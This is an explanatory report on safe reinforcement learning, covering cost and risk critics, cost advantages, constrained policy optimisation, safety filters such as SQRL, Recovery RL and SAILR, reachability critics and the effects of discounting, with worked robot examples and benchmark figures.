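# Training safe reinforcement-learning policies with risk critics and cost advantages

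## Rewards, costs, critics and advantages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims only to maximise the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost, which records harm or rule-breaking, such as a collision or driving above a speed limit. Training must then raise the total reward while keeping the total cost down.

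An engineer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision and leave the rest of the method unchanged. But to set the penalty, the engineer must decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth, which few people know in advance. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) argues that for many applications, specifying constraints alongside the reward is more convenient than shaping all behaviour through the reward. A constraint needs only a limit, such as 25 units of cost per episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

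### Return, value and advantage

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a state s it gives each action a a probability π(a|s), and in current practice it is a neural network whose parameters θ change during training. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training tries to maximise its average:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 (0.99 is common). Two further functions break this average down by starting point. The value function V_R(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy acts as it normally does. The action-value function Q_R(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in that state and follows the policy afterwards. The reward advantage is the difference between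 them:

A_R(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s)

It is positive when an action brings more return than the policy's average in that state, and negative when it brings less.

Take a robot in a single state with three possible actions, after any of which the episode ends. It can go fast, go slowly or stand still, and its present policy picks each with probability 1/3. Going fast earns the most and costs the most. The policy's average return is 6 and its average cost is 2, which gives the advantages in the last two columns. (The cost advantage, A_C, is the same subtraction with cost in place of reward.)

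| Action | Return | Cost | A_R | A_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 12 | 5 | +6 | +3 |
| Go slowly | 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | −6 | −2 |

Policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most of this work, turn advantages into changes of θ. They estimate the direction in which the expected return rises fastest:

∇J(π) = E[ Σ_t A_R(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ]

The term ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. The advantage multiplies this term and sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. Other weights, such as the total reward, would also be right on average, but Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance, or noise from one batch of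 data to the next. For example, if the weight is the robot's return, every sample of going slowly pushes that action's probability up with a weight of 6, even though the action is only average, and only the pushes from other samples cancel this out. The advantage of an average action is zero, so using it as the weight removes the push.

Nobody knows V_R exactly for a real task, so the algorithm learns an estimate of it, called a critic. The critic is a function, nearly always a second neural network, that takes a state (or a state and an action) and predicts the total still to come. The policy is called the actor, and a method that uses both is called an actor-critic method.

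### Costs, limits and the cost critic

The standard formal setting for safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of states, actions, rewards and random transitions, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds a cost c_t at each step and a cost limit d. The problem becomes

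maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost, with the same discounting as the return. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to follow the ideas.

Everything defined for reward now has a twin. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as in nearly every paper in the field, the definitions stay the same and c simply replaces r. V_C(s) is the expected total cost from state s, Q_C(s, a) is the expected total cost after action a, and the cost advantage is

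A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s).

A cost critic is a learned estimate of V_C or Q_C. A positive A_C means an action is more costly than the policy's average, so lower values are better, unlike with reward. Some papers flip the sign by treating cost as a negative reward, but positive means worse throughout this report.

A negative cost advantage means that an action costs less than the policy's average, but the action can still incur a cost. In the example, going slowly has an A_C of −1 and still costs 1 every time. For a policy that always goes fast, the same action would have an A_C of −4, because that policy's average cost is 5. Cost advantages average to zero for any policy, whether careful or reckless, so they rank actions but don't measure how much cost the policy incurs overall. An algorithm that must respect a cost limit therefore has to track J_C separately.

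The limit applies only to the average cost, so nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250 satisfy a limit of 25. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that many CMDP algorithms constrain expected cost but do not by themselves guarantee that every trajectory stays in the safe region. This is one reason researchers have built critics for other quantities, such as the probability of ever failing or the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. "Risk critic" covers all of these as well as the cost critic. A risk advantage is the corresponding difference for a risk critic, with the same sign convention as the cost advantage.

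### Estimating an advantage from experience

A critic predicts, and the episode then shows what happened. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual recipe for combining the two, starts from the surprise at a single step:

δ_t = r_t + γV_R(s_{t+1}) − V_R(s_t)

The cost version has c_t and V_C in the same places. Suppose the cost critic predicts 4 units of future cost from the present state. The robot acts, incurs a cost of 1 and arrives in a state from which the critic predicts 5. Then δ = 1 + 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 1.95, so the action looks about two units more costly than the critic had expected. GAE adds up this surprise and all the later ones with shrinking weights:

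Â_t = δ_t + (γκ)δ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The hat marks an estimate. Most papers write λ for the decay parameter κ, but λ has another job in safe reinforcement learning.

With κ = 0, only the first surprise counts, so the estimate has little noise but includes the critic's errors. With κ = 1, the sum equals the observed total minus V(s_t). This is correct on average however bad the critic is, but it has high variance, as Schulman and colleagues note, because it depends on chance events throughout the rest of the episode. In practice, κ is set in between, commonly at 0.95 with γ = 0.99. A surprise eleven steps later then counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a surprise a hundred steps later counts about 0.2 per cent as much. If a bad turn leads to a collision a hundred steps later, almost none of the blame reaches the turn directly. It has to pass through the cost critic's predictions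 for the states in between, so whether the policy learns to avoid the turn depends on how good those predictions are.

### How far one update may go

Advantages describe the policy that collected the data, and an update replaces that policy. An exact formula, the performance difference lemma, connects the old policy π with any new one π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_R(s, a) ], with s and a drawn from the new policy π′

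The identity averages the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy will visit. The same identity holds for cost. An algorithm cannot collect those states before it runs the new policy, so it uses the old policy's states instead. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) showed that this substitution is accurate for a small enough step and gets worse as the policies move apart. For example, a robot that has always taken corners slowly has no data on what happens after it enters one at speed. The paper's algorithm, TRPO, therefore maximises the estimated improvement within a trust region, where the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities stays below a fixed bound. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

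TRPO needs fairly heavy second-order mathematics at each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced as a simpler substitute, works with the ratio ρ_t between an action's new probability and its old one. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â_t )

where clip holds the ratio inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. For the robot's fast option, with an advantage of +6, the objective rises until the probability has gone from 0.33 to 0.40 and is flat from there on. Nothing forbids a larger change, but there is no longer any gain from it. The minimum covers updates that have gone the wrong way: if the probability of a good action has dropped by more than a fifth, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and the gradient still pushes back up. On seven simulated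 robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without clipping or any other brake it averaged −0.39, a figure that owes its sign to a collapse on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping in the same terms, as an approximation to a trust region without the second-order overhead.

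For cost, the pessimistic choice is the larger value. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) therefore uses the same clipped expression for the cost advantage but takes the maximum instead of the minimum, so the algorithm errs towards overestimating the harm of a change. It also stops an update early if the KL divergence grows too large, because clipping alone does not bound it.

### What "using the cost advantage instead" can mean

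Safe reinforcement-learning algorithms are sometimes described as using the cost advantage in place of the reward advantage. This can mean a step that only lowers cost, a weighted mixture of the two advantages, or an update that still maximises the reward advantage but uses the cost advantage as a constraint or a second gradient. Each changes the robot's policy differently. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that one update can change each action's probability by at most a fifth of its old value, and that the cost limit is 2, the current average cost.

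**A cost-only step** ignores reward and follows −A_C. Standing still has the lowest cost advantage, so the step shifts probability to it from going fast. Cost falls from 2 to 1.67 and return falls from 6 to 5.2. Repeating this update for long enough produces a robot that never moves, which is safe but useless. Algorithms therefore use it only when a policy is over its limit, and it is then called a recovery step. Belouadah and colleagues derive the shortest such step, which goes straight down the gradient of the cost and has a length equal to the excess over the limit divided by the steepness of that gradient. Their own algorithm converts this step into extra weight on cost while the policy is over the limit, rather than taking the step by itself.

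**A weighted mixture** replaces A_R with the mixed advantage A_R − λA_C, where the Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Most algorithms raise λ while the policy exceeds its cost limit and lower it while the policy is below. The mixed advantages of the three actions are 6 − 3λ for going fast, λ for going slowly and −6 + 2λ for standing still. Going fast has the highest mixed advantage when λ is below 1.5, going slowly when λ is between 1.5 and 6, and standing still when λ is above 6.

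Using a mixed advantage does not guarantee that every update lowers expected cost. At λ = 2 the mixed advantages are 0, +2 and −2, so the update moves probability from standing still to going slowly. Expected cost rises from 2 to 2.07, even though training with this λ eventually produces a policy with an expected cost of only 1.

**A constraint** leaves the reward advantage as the thing to maximise. The cost advantage enters through the performance difference lemma, as a forecast of the new policy's cost. The version that Achiam and colleagues use, which adds a trust region, requires

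J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d

where the first term is the old policy's cost and the average runs over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. (The factor in front of the average drops out of the one-step example.) This supplies the overall level of cost that the advantage by itself lacks. For the robot, the best permitted update raises going slowly to 0.40 and trims the other two actions slightly. Return rises to 6.24 and cost stays at 2.

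| Update | Fast | Slowly | Still | Return | Cost | Where repeated updates end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.00 | 2.00 | – |
| Reward advantage only | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.80 | 2.33 | always fast: return 12, cost 5 |
| Cost-only step | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 5.20 | 1.67 | always still: return 0, cost 0 |
| Mixture, λ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 6.40 | 2.07 | always slowly: return 6, cost 1 |
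| Constraint, d = 2 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 6.24 | 2.00 | fast 1/4, slowly 3/4: return 7.5, cost 2 |

The last entry in the table gives a reason to set a cost limit rather than a fixed penalty. The best policy with an average cost of 2 chooses randomly between going fast and going slowly, and no fixed λ makes it the only optimal policy. Always going fast is optimal when λ is just below 1.5, always going slowly is optimal when λ is just above 1.5, and the two tie at exactly 1.5.

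The second-gradient variant computes one gradient from A_R and another from A_C, then combines them according to their geometry. One simple rule removes the part of the reward gradient that would raise cost. Applied to the robot's advantages, (+6, 0, −6) for reward and (+3, −1, −2) for cost, it leaves (−0.43, +2.14, −1.71). This pushes the policy towards going slowly, mostly at the expense of standing still, which raises return and leaves cost unchanged. A mixed advantage with λ = 2.14 gives the same result. In this variant, however, the angle between the two gradients sets the weight anew at each update, whereas a Lagrange multiplier builds up over many updates from past violations.

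Only the cost-only step replaces the reward advantage with the cost advantage. The other updates keep the reward advantage and differ in who or what sets the trade-off between reward and cost.

### Safety Gymnasium

Most experiments in this field since 2023 use *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of tasks in a physics simulator, each of which returns a reward and a separate cost at every step. It is the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym of 2019, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counted among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

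The robots range from easy to hard to control. Point moves on a plane with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Racecar steers like a real vehicle. Doggo and Ant walk on four legs, and Ant has eight joints to coordinate. The velocity tasks use a separate set of walking and swimming robots, including a humanoid.

| Task | What earns reward | Cost per episode of PPO without a constraint |
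|---|---|---|
| Goal | reaching a series of marked places | 48 (Point) |
| Button | touching whichever button is lit | 151 (Point) |
| Push | moving a box to a series of places | 58 (Point) |
| Circle | moving along a circle | 203 (Point) |
| Velocity | running fast | 944 (Ant) |

The sources of cost vary with the task. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area on the floor or touches a pillar. The goal tasks add fragile vases that the robot must not knock or shift, and the button tasks add moving obstacles. In the circle tasks, the robot incurs a cost for crossing a boundary that cuts off part of the circle, so the path with the most reward is deliberately different from the permitted one. In the velocity tasks, every step above a set speed has a cost of 1.

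The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, and the table shows that a policy trained on reward alone exceeds it in all five tasks. This limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs, whereas the formal definition of J_C discounts later costs. The velocity figure must be an undiscounted sum, because with γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, a discounted total cannot exceed 100.

Constrained methods can also exceed the cost limit. In tests by Ji and colleagues on the Point robot's first goal task, unconstrained PPO reached a return of 26.3 at a cost of 48.2. Constrained policy optimisation reached a return of 20.5 at a cost of 27.4, slightly over the limit, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had less than half of unconstrained PPO's return and still had a cost of 37.6. Each figure averages only ten evaluation runs across a few random seeds, and results on the navigation tasks vary considerably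 during training, so small differences between methods on a single task mean little.

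## Risk as the probability of failure, from 2001 to learned safety critics

A cost limit of 25 per episode suits a robot that can brush against a hazard a few times without much damage. When a single failure ends the run, as an explosion in a chemical plant would, it is more natural to limit the probability that one ever happens. Peter Geibel defined risk as this probability in 2001. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, then built an algorithm that learns the probability as a second value function and maximises return while keeping the risk below a threshold.

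### Turning a probability into a cost

Geibel and Wysotzki mark certain states as error states, such as a reactor above its maximum temperature, and end the episode when the process enters one. The risk of a state s under the current policy is

ρ(s) = P( the process enters an error state at some point | it starts in s )

Reinforcement learning estimates expected totals, so the failure probability must be expressed as one. The construction adds a final state that follows every ending, good or bad. The step from an error state into the final state costs 1, and all other steps cost 0. A failed episode then has a total cost of 1, because it can fail only once, and any other episode has a total of 0. The expected total cost therefore equals the failure probability. For example, if 13 episodes in 100 fail, the average cost is 0.13. The cost is incurred on leaving the error state, not on entering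 it, so that the error state itself has a risk of 1. The equality holds only if later costs are not discounted, and several later methods do discount them.

The state-action risk is the probability of failure after taking action a and then following the policy:

ρ(s, a) = E[ c + ρ(s′) ]

Here c is the cost of the step and s′ is the next state. Subtracting ρ(s) gives the risk advantage. A risk of 0.2 means that one in five episodes fails from that state, whereas the output of a general cost critic has no such fixed meaning.

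The user sets a threshold ω, and the task is to maximise the expected return while ρ(s) ≤ ω in every starting state of interest. The algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for each action and simply picks the best one, so there is no policy gradient for the risk critic to change. It scores actions by

ξ Q_R(s, a) − ρ(s, a)

where ξ is a weight on return. This ranks actions exactly as the mixed advantage does with λ = 1/ξ.

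Training begins with ξ = 0, so the algorithm minimises only risk. The resulting policy has the lowest risk the algorithm can reach, which shows whether the threshold is achievable. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step, relearning each time from the previous estimates, until the risk in some starting state exceeds ω. Geibel and Wysotzki call the procedure a heuristic because it considers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The best constrained policy may have to randomise, like the robot that goes fast a quarter of the time.

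### A grid and a feed tank

The first test was a 6 × 6 grid with 11 error states along its left and bottom edges. One goal is beside those edges and the other is in the far corner. The agent earns 1 for reaching either goal, with a discount factor of 0.9, but each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. The risk threshold ω was 0.13. Training on reward alone gave an average value of 0.46 and left two squares above the threshold. The minimum-risk policy, which heads for the distant goal from more squares, brought all 25 ordinary squares under the threshold. Its average value was 0.442, so minimising risk lowered the value by only 4 per cent in this small grid. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that also kept all 25 squares under the threshold.

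The second test was to control a tank that feeds a distillation column. For 16 time steps, the controller should keep the outflow near 0.8 while random inflows change the tank level. It fails if the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Li and colleagues solved this problem in 2002 with a nonlinear programming method that assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. The learning algorithm assumes neither. The table gives the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so smaller is better.

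| Controller | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear programming, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

Much of the best controller's advantage comes from using feedback on the tank level. Of the two controllers that fix their outflows in advance, the learned one performs better at 20 per cent risk but worse at 10 per cent. For the controller with feedback, halving the permitted risk made the deviation 2.6 times as large, a much greater loss of performance than in the grid. In a harder version that also required the concentrations of two substances to stay within range, the lowest risk the algorithm reached was 6.2 per cent.

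### Penalties and variance as alternatives

The alternative is a large negative reward for entering an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then doesn't know the remaining risk and cannot set it to, say, one in ten, but they don't claim that a penalty leads to different behaviour. When return and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ produces the same optimal deterministic policies as a penalty of 1/ξ on failure. The second value function measures the risk, which the designer needs to know to choose the right penalty.

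Another tradition in reinforcement learning treats risk as variability of the return, or as its worst outcomes. Either measure can differ greatly from the probability of failure, as the feed tank shows. A controller that always chooses an outflow of 0.8 has a deviation of zero in every run, so its return has no variance and its worst case is the best possible. Yet with the inflows in the paper, the level climbs from 0.4 to an average of 0.74 after four steps, and ordinary variation carries it past 0.75 in about three runs out of ten. Geibel and Wysotzki also ran a risk-sensitive algorithm that Neuneier and Mihatsch had published in 1999, which has a parameter that ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Changing the parameter made little difference to the result, because the algorithm had no variability to reduce. This objection is limited to measures based on the spread of the return, and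 critics that model the spread of cost are a separate development.

### Safety critics in deep reinforcement learning

Geibel and Wysotzki had used small neural networks for the tank. Fifteen years later, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a much larger version of the same critic for walking robots and robotic hands, and called it a safety critic. Their method, SQRL, needs only a label I(s) that is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped its object and 0 otherwise. The critic learns from the recursion

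Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

In a failed state the value is 1. In any other state it is the discounted estimate for the next state and action.

A critic needs examples of falls to learn to predict them, so SQRL has two phases. The robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task with the critic already in place. If the critic learned from everything the robot did during practice, it could rate a careful action as dangerous merely because an early, random policy chose the later actions and the robot fell. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore fit the critic to runs in which it had already screened the actions.

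SQRL uses the critic both as a filter and in the policy gradient. At each step it samples several actions, discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold ε and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. While the robot learns the real task, the policy's objective also includes ν(ε − Q_safe), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. This term gradually trains the policy to stop proposing actions that the filter would reject.

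With SQRL, a four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5 per cent of episodes while learning to run at 0.4, roughly a third as often as with the same algorithm without a safety critic. A simulated hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, but rotated it better with the unconstrained algorithm. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a risk threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy during training stays within the threshold, but the proof assumes an exact critic and practice data that cover everything the robot meets later. They state that their experiments don't satisfy these assumptions.

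In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same critic but keep it out of the main policy's objective. They argue that a single policy learns neither job well if it must both explore and avoid violations. Their task policy trains on reward alone. Whenever it proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, a separate recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy receives no reward and trains only to minimise the critic's risk estimate. Because it takes over only in dangerous states, this complete replacement of reward by risk doesn't leave the robot standing still for ever.

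Filtering actions can interfere with learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy swerves. If the training data record the swerve as the action, the task policy gets no feedback on its own proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action with the outcome of the swerve, so the task policy learns as if the correction were part of the environment. The critic is first trained on a small set of violations collected beforehand, so the task policy doesn't have to cause every violation the critic learns from. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. However, the task policy itself isn't trained to be safe, so the filter has to stay on after training ends.

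### An advantage as the filter

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, wanted a policy that would remain safe once the filter was gone. Their method, SAILR, starts from a backup policy μ that is safe from the usual starting point, though it may be useless at the task. One example is a controller that brakes. SAILR blocks an action and hands control to μ when

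Q_C^μ(s, a) − V_C^μ(s) > η

The left side is a cost advantage measured against the backup policy instead of the learner's own policy. It is the increase in the probability of failure if the robot takes action a before the backup takes over, compared with the backup taking over immediately.

SQRL and Recovery RL compare the risk itself with a threshold, whereas SAILR uses the advantage. The two tests give different results in states where failure is already likely. Suppose a robot is sliding off a table and the backup would fail with probability 0.9 whichever action the robot takes next. A risk filter with a threshold of 0.05 rejects every action. SAILR allows them all because each has an advantage of about 0, so the learner can try something the backup wouldn't do.

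By the performance difference lemma, the filtered policy's expected cost equals the backup's cost plus a multiple of the average advantage of the actions taken. With η = 0, the filter allows only actions with an advantage of zero or less, so the filtered policy is at least as safe as the backup from the usual starting point.

Each intervention also ends the episode in the learner's training data with a reward of −1, and ordinary PPO maximises this altered reward. The critic therefore filters actions directly and changes the gradient only through the reward. However, the learner never explores the actions that the filter blocks. Wagener and colleagues bound the loss in return by 2/(1−γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, plus any loss from PPO not fully optimising the altered reward. With γ = 0.99 and a probability of 1 per cent, the first term adds at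 most 2 to the loss, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

SAILR had far fewer violations during training than constrained policy optimisation and two Lagrangian methods on two tasks, a robot following a circle and a two-legged runner (half-cheetah). On half-cheetah the difference was orders of magnitude. Its returns after training matched or exceeded theirs. One variant on half-cheetah, which used a crude rule based on the predicted height of one body part, had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Wagener and colleagues attribute this to states in which the rule blocks every action. If a policy cannot avoid the penalty in such a state, collecting reward on the way there may still be worthwhile. In the main experiments they also replaced the 0-or-1 cost with one that rises near the unsafe region, so the critic there overestimated the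 probability of failure by design.

### Risk from a classifier, and rewards that risk cancels

All the critics so far learn by passing estimates backwards from one step to the one before. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier instead. It would need examples of safe actions, and nobody can be sure that an action will never lead to failure. They avoid the problem by contrasting state-action pairs from failed runs with pairs from all runs, safe or not. If F is the classifier's output, Bayes' theorem gives

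P( failure | s, a ) = F / (1 − F)

An output of 1/3 means a risk of 1/2, and an output of 1/2 means certain failure, so they cap F at 1/2.

The risk estimate p changes the gradient, because the policy trains on the reward r − λp. It also ends a training episode early when p for the next action exceeds 0.9. This is a crude filter that blocks the action without offering a safer one. The penalty counts the same possible failure at every step, so a policy that spends ten steps at a risk of 0.5 accumulates a penalty of 5λ before discounting. The summed risk is not a probability, so a limit on it has no direct meaning. The published pseudocode also stores only the last state-action pair before each violation as an example of danger, which biases the classifier towards predicting imminent failure rather than failure at any time.

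The method reached high returns with few violations in four simulated walking and running tasks, each run with three random seeds, and clearly beat two Lagrangian methods. Compared with a method that learns a model of the robot's dynamics, it did slightly worse on the ant and cheetah robots and better on the hopper and humanoid.

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, let the critic change the reward by multiplication. Their notion of failure is different too. A run is unsafe if its total cost goes over the limit, so a robot may incur some cost as long as it stays within the budget. The policy needs to know how much budget remains, and SCPO therefore adds the cost so far to the state. The critic estimates q(s, a), the probability that the whole run stays within the limit, which is 1 minus the risk. Each reward then becomes

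r′(s, a) = r(s, a) · q(s, a)^k

An action that always breaks the limit gets no reward, and a perfectly safe action keeps its full reward. The exponent k controls how heavily the method penalizes actions in between. In one of the paper's examples, a policy chooses with equal probability between a safe action and a risky one that breaks the limit half the time. The published advantages correspond to returns of 200 for the risky action and 20 for the safe one.

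| k | Return credited to the risky action | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | +90 |
| 1 | 100 | +40 |
| 4 | 12.5 | −3.75 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −9.6 |
| ∞ | 0 | −10 |

With k = 1, training still favours an action that fails half the time. But k can also be too large. If the safest available action stays within the limit only 70 per cent of the time, an infinite k cancels every reward, so all advantages become zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. In the paper's example of this case, training favours the safer action with k = 8 but not with k = 4. Mhamed and Gu also subtract a cost term, with weight β, that grows as q falls. When every run breaks the limit, only this term remains, so the update only reduces cost, much like a recovery step.

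SCPO's critic influences the policy only through the gradient and doesn't filter actions. There is no Lagrange multiplier to learn, but the user has to choose k and β. On four tasks with a ball-shaped robot, SCPO brought cost under the limit faster than constrained policy optimisation and three other constrained methods. Its returns were similar on most tasks and clearly higher on one. The robot is easy to control, and each curve averages four seeds.

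### Whether a violation can still be avoided

A failure probability depends on the current policy. A risk of 0.9 can mean that the policy drives badly from a safe position, or that no driver could avoid a crash from there. Reachability critics, which come from control theory, separate these cases. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, defines the feasible set of a policy as the states from which that policy never enters a failure state. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy could always avoid failure. A car heading for a wall ten metres away at motorway speed is outside this set, even though it has not crashed yet.

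The critic for this purpose takes the worst violation along a path instead of adding violations up. Let h(s) be positive when a state breaks the constraint and zero or negative when it does not. For a robot that must stay one metre away from obstacles, h could be 1 minus the distance in metres. The value and its backup are

V_h(s) = max over all future times t of h(s_t)

V_h(s) = max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }

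If the robot passes obstacles at distances of 5, 2, 0.5 and 3 metres, h takes the values −4, −1, 0.5 and −2, and V_h at the start is 0.5. The robot never comes too close if V_h is zero or less, so the boundary between safe and unsafe is always at zero. A critic of discounted failures has no such natural boundary when its estimates are imperfect. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared the two kinds of critic on a point mass moving along a line, where the exact answer is available. SQRL's learning rule recovered most of the safe region, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

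*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds its algorithm, RCRL, on this critic. Inside the largest feasible set, RCRL maximises return subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0. Outside it, where a violation is eventually certain, RCRL ignores return and minimises V_h. A neural network supplies a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, which should become small in feasible states and large elsewhere. The critic therefore changes the policy gradient, with a weight that varies by state, and doesn't filter actions. This is expected to reduce needless caution, because a policy trained with the true boundary of the feasible set can use the whole set.

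*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the algorithm RESPO, raises three objections to RCRL. First, the training signal is weak because it doesn't reflect improvements that leave the worst moment unchanged. A robot that has two near misses and learns to avoid the milder one gets no credit. Second, the backup is valid only when both the policy and the environment are deterministic, since the maximum of an average differs from the average of a maximum. Third, outside the feasible set, minimizing the worst violation doesn't ensure that the robot returns to safety, even where a return is possible.

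RESPO takes the maximum along each path of an indicator that is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere, then averages over random futures. The maximum is 1 if the path contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of ever violating the constraint, which is Geibel's risk. RESPO uses this probability to determine which states are feasible. To improve the policy, it uses an ordinary sum of costs, which falls with every violation avoided. Like RCRL, it optimizes for reward inside the feasible set and for safety alone outside it, and it does so through the gradient.

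### What discounting does to a probability

A learned failure probability usually needs a discount factor. In a task that never ends, the undiscounted backup for a loop of safe states is ρ(s) = ρ(s′). Any constant satisfies this equation, so a critic that starts at 0.7 all around the loop never moves to the correct value of 0. Multiplying by γ at each step leaves 0 as the only solution. What the critic then learns is called the constraint decay function:

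F(s) = E[ γ^N ]

N is the number of steps until the first violation, and γ^N counts as 0 if no violation occurs. SQRL's safety critic has the same form, because its recursion multiplies by γ once for each step before the failure and then stops.

F is zero exactly when the policy never fails, so it works well as a test of feasibility. Any other value mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps has a value of 0.37, and one that is certain to happen in 300 steps has a value of 0.049. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the second failure, as well as a 4.9 per cent chance of failing immediately.

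Geibel and Wysotzki had already noted that discounted risk underestimates the true risk. They interpreted discounted risk as the probability of failing before the task stops, if it stopped with probability 1 − γ at every step. Wagener and colleagues show that it is also a weighted average of the probabilities of failing within one step, two steps, three steps and so on, with each weight γ times the previous one. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, which is short for an episode of 1,000 steps. The remedy from 2005 was to keep two estimates, using the discounted risk for learning and the undiscounted risk for checking the threshold.

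### Certificates for reaching a goal safely

Discounting errs in the other direction when the critic predicts success, because it underestimates the probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks in which a robot must, with probability at least p, reach a target without entering an unsafe region, while using as little battery charge or effort as possible. A discounted critic counts each success as γ^T, where T is the arrival time. Since γ^T is at most 1, the result is a lower bound on the probability of success, which Pan and colleagues call a reach-avoid probability certificate.

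A critic that sees a signal only on arrival learns slowly, so their version also uses a graded measure of progress:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ E[ V(s′) ] } }

h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, where M is positive. g is −M at the target and positive elsewhere, where it can vary, for example, with the distance to the target. An unsafe state therefore has the value M, the target has the value −M, and every other state takes the discounted average of the values of the states that follow, kept within these bounds. When V(s) is negative, the probability of reaching the target safely from s is at least −V(s)/M. Pan and colleagues compared this backup with one that uses only arrival at the target, under the same training budget.

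| Task | Safe arrivals, target signal only | Safe arrivals, graded signal |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper | 32% | 94% |
| Point robot | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

The bound becomes too cautious on long journeys. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to arrive in 200 steps has a certificate of only 0.13, and no journey of more than 68 steps can reach p = 0.5. The algorithm, RAPCPO, therefore learns a compensation factor, the average of γ^T over successful runs, and divides the certificate by it. The corrected estimate is more realistic, but it is no longer a proven lower bound.

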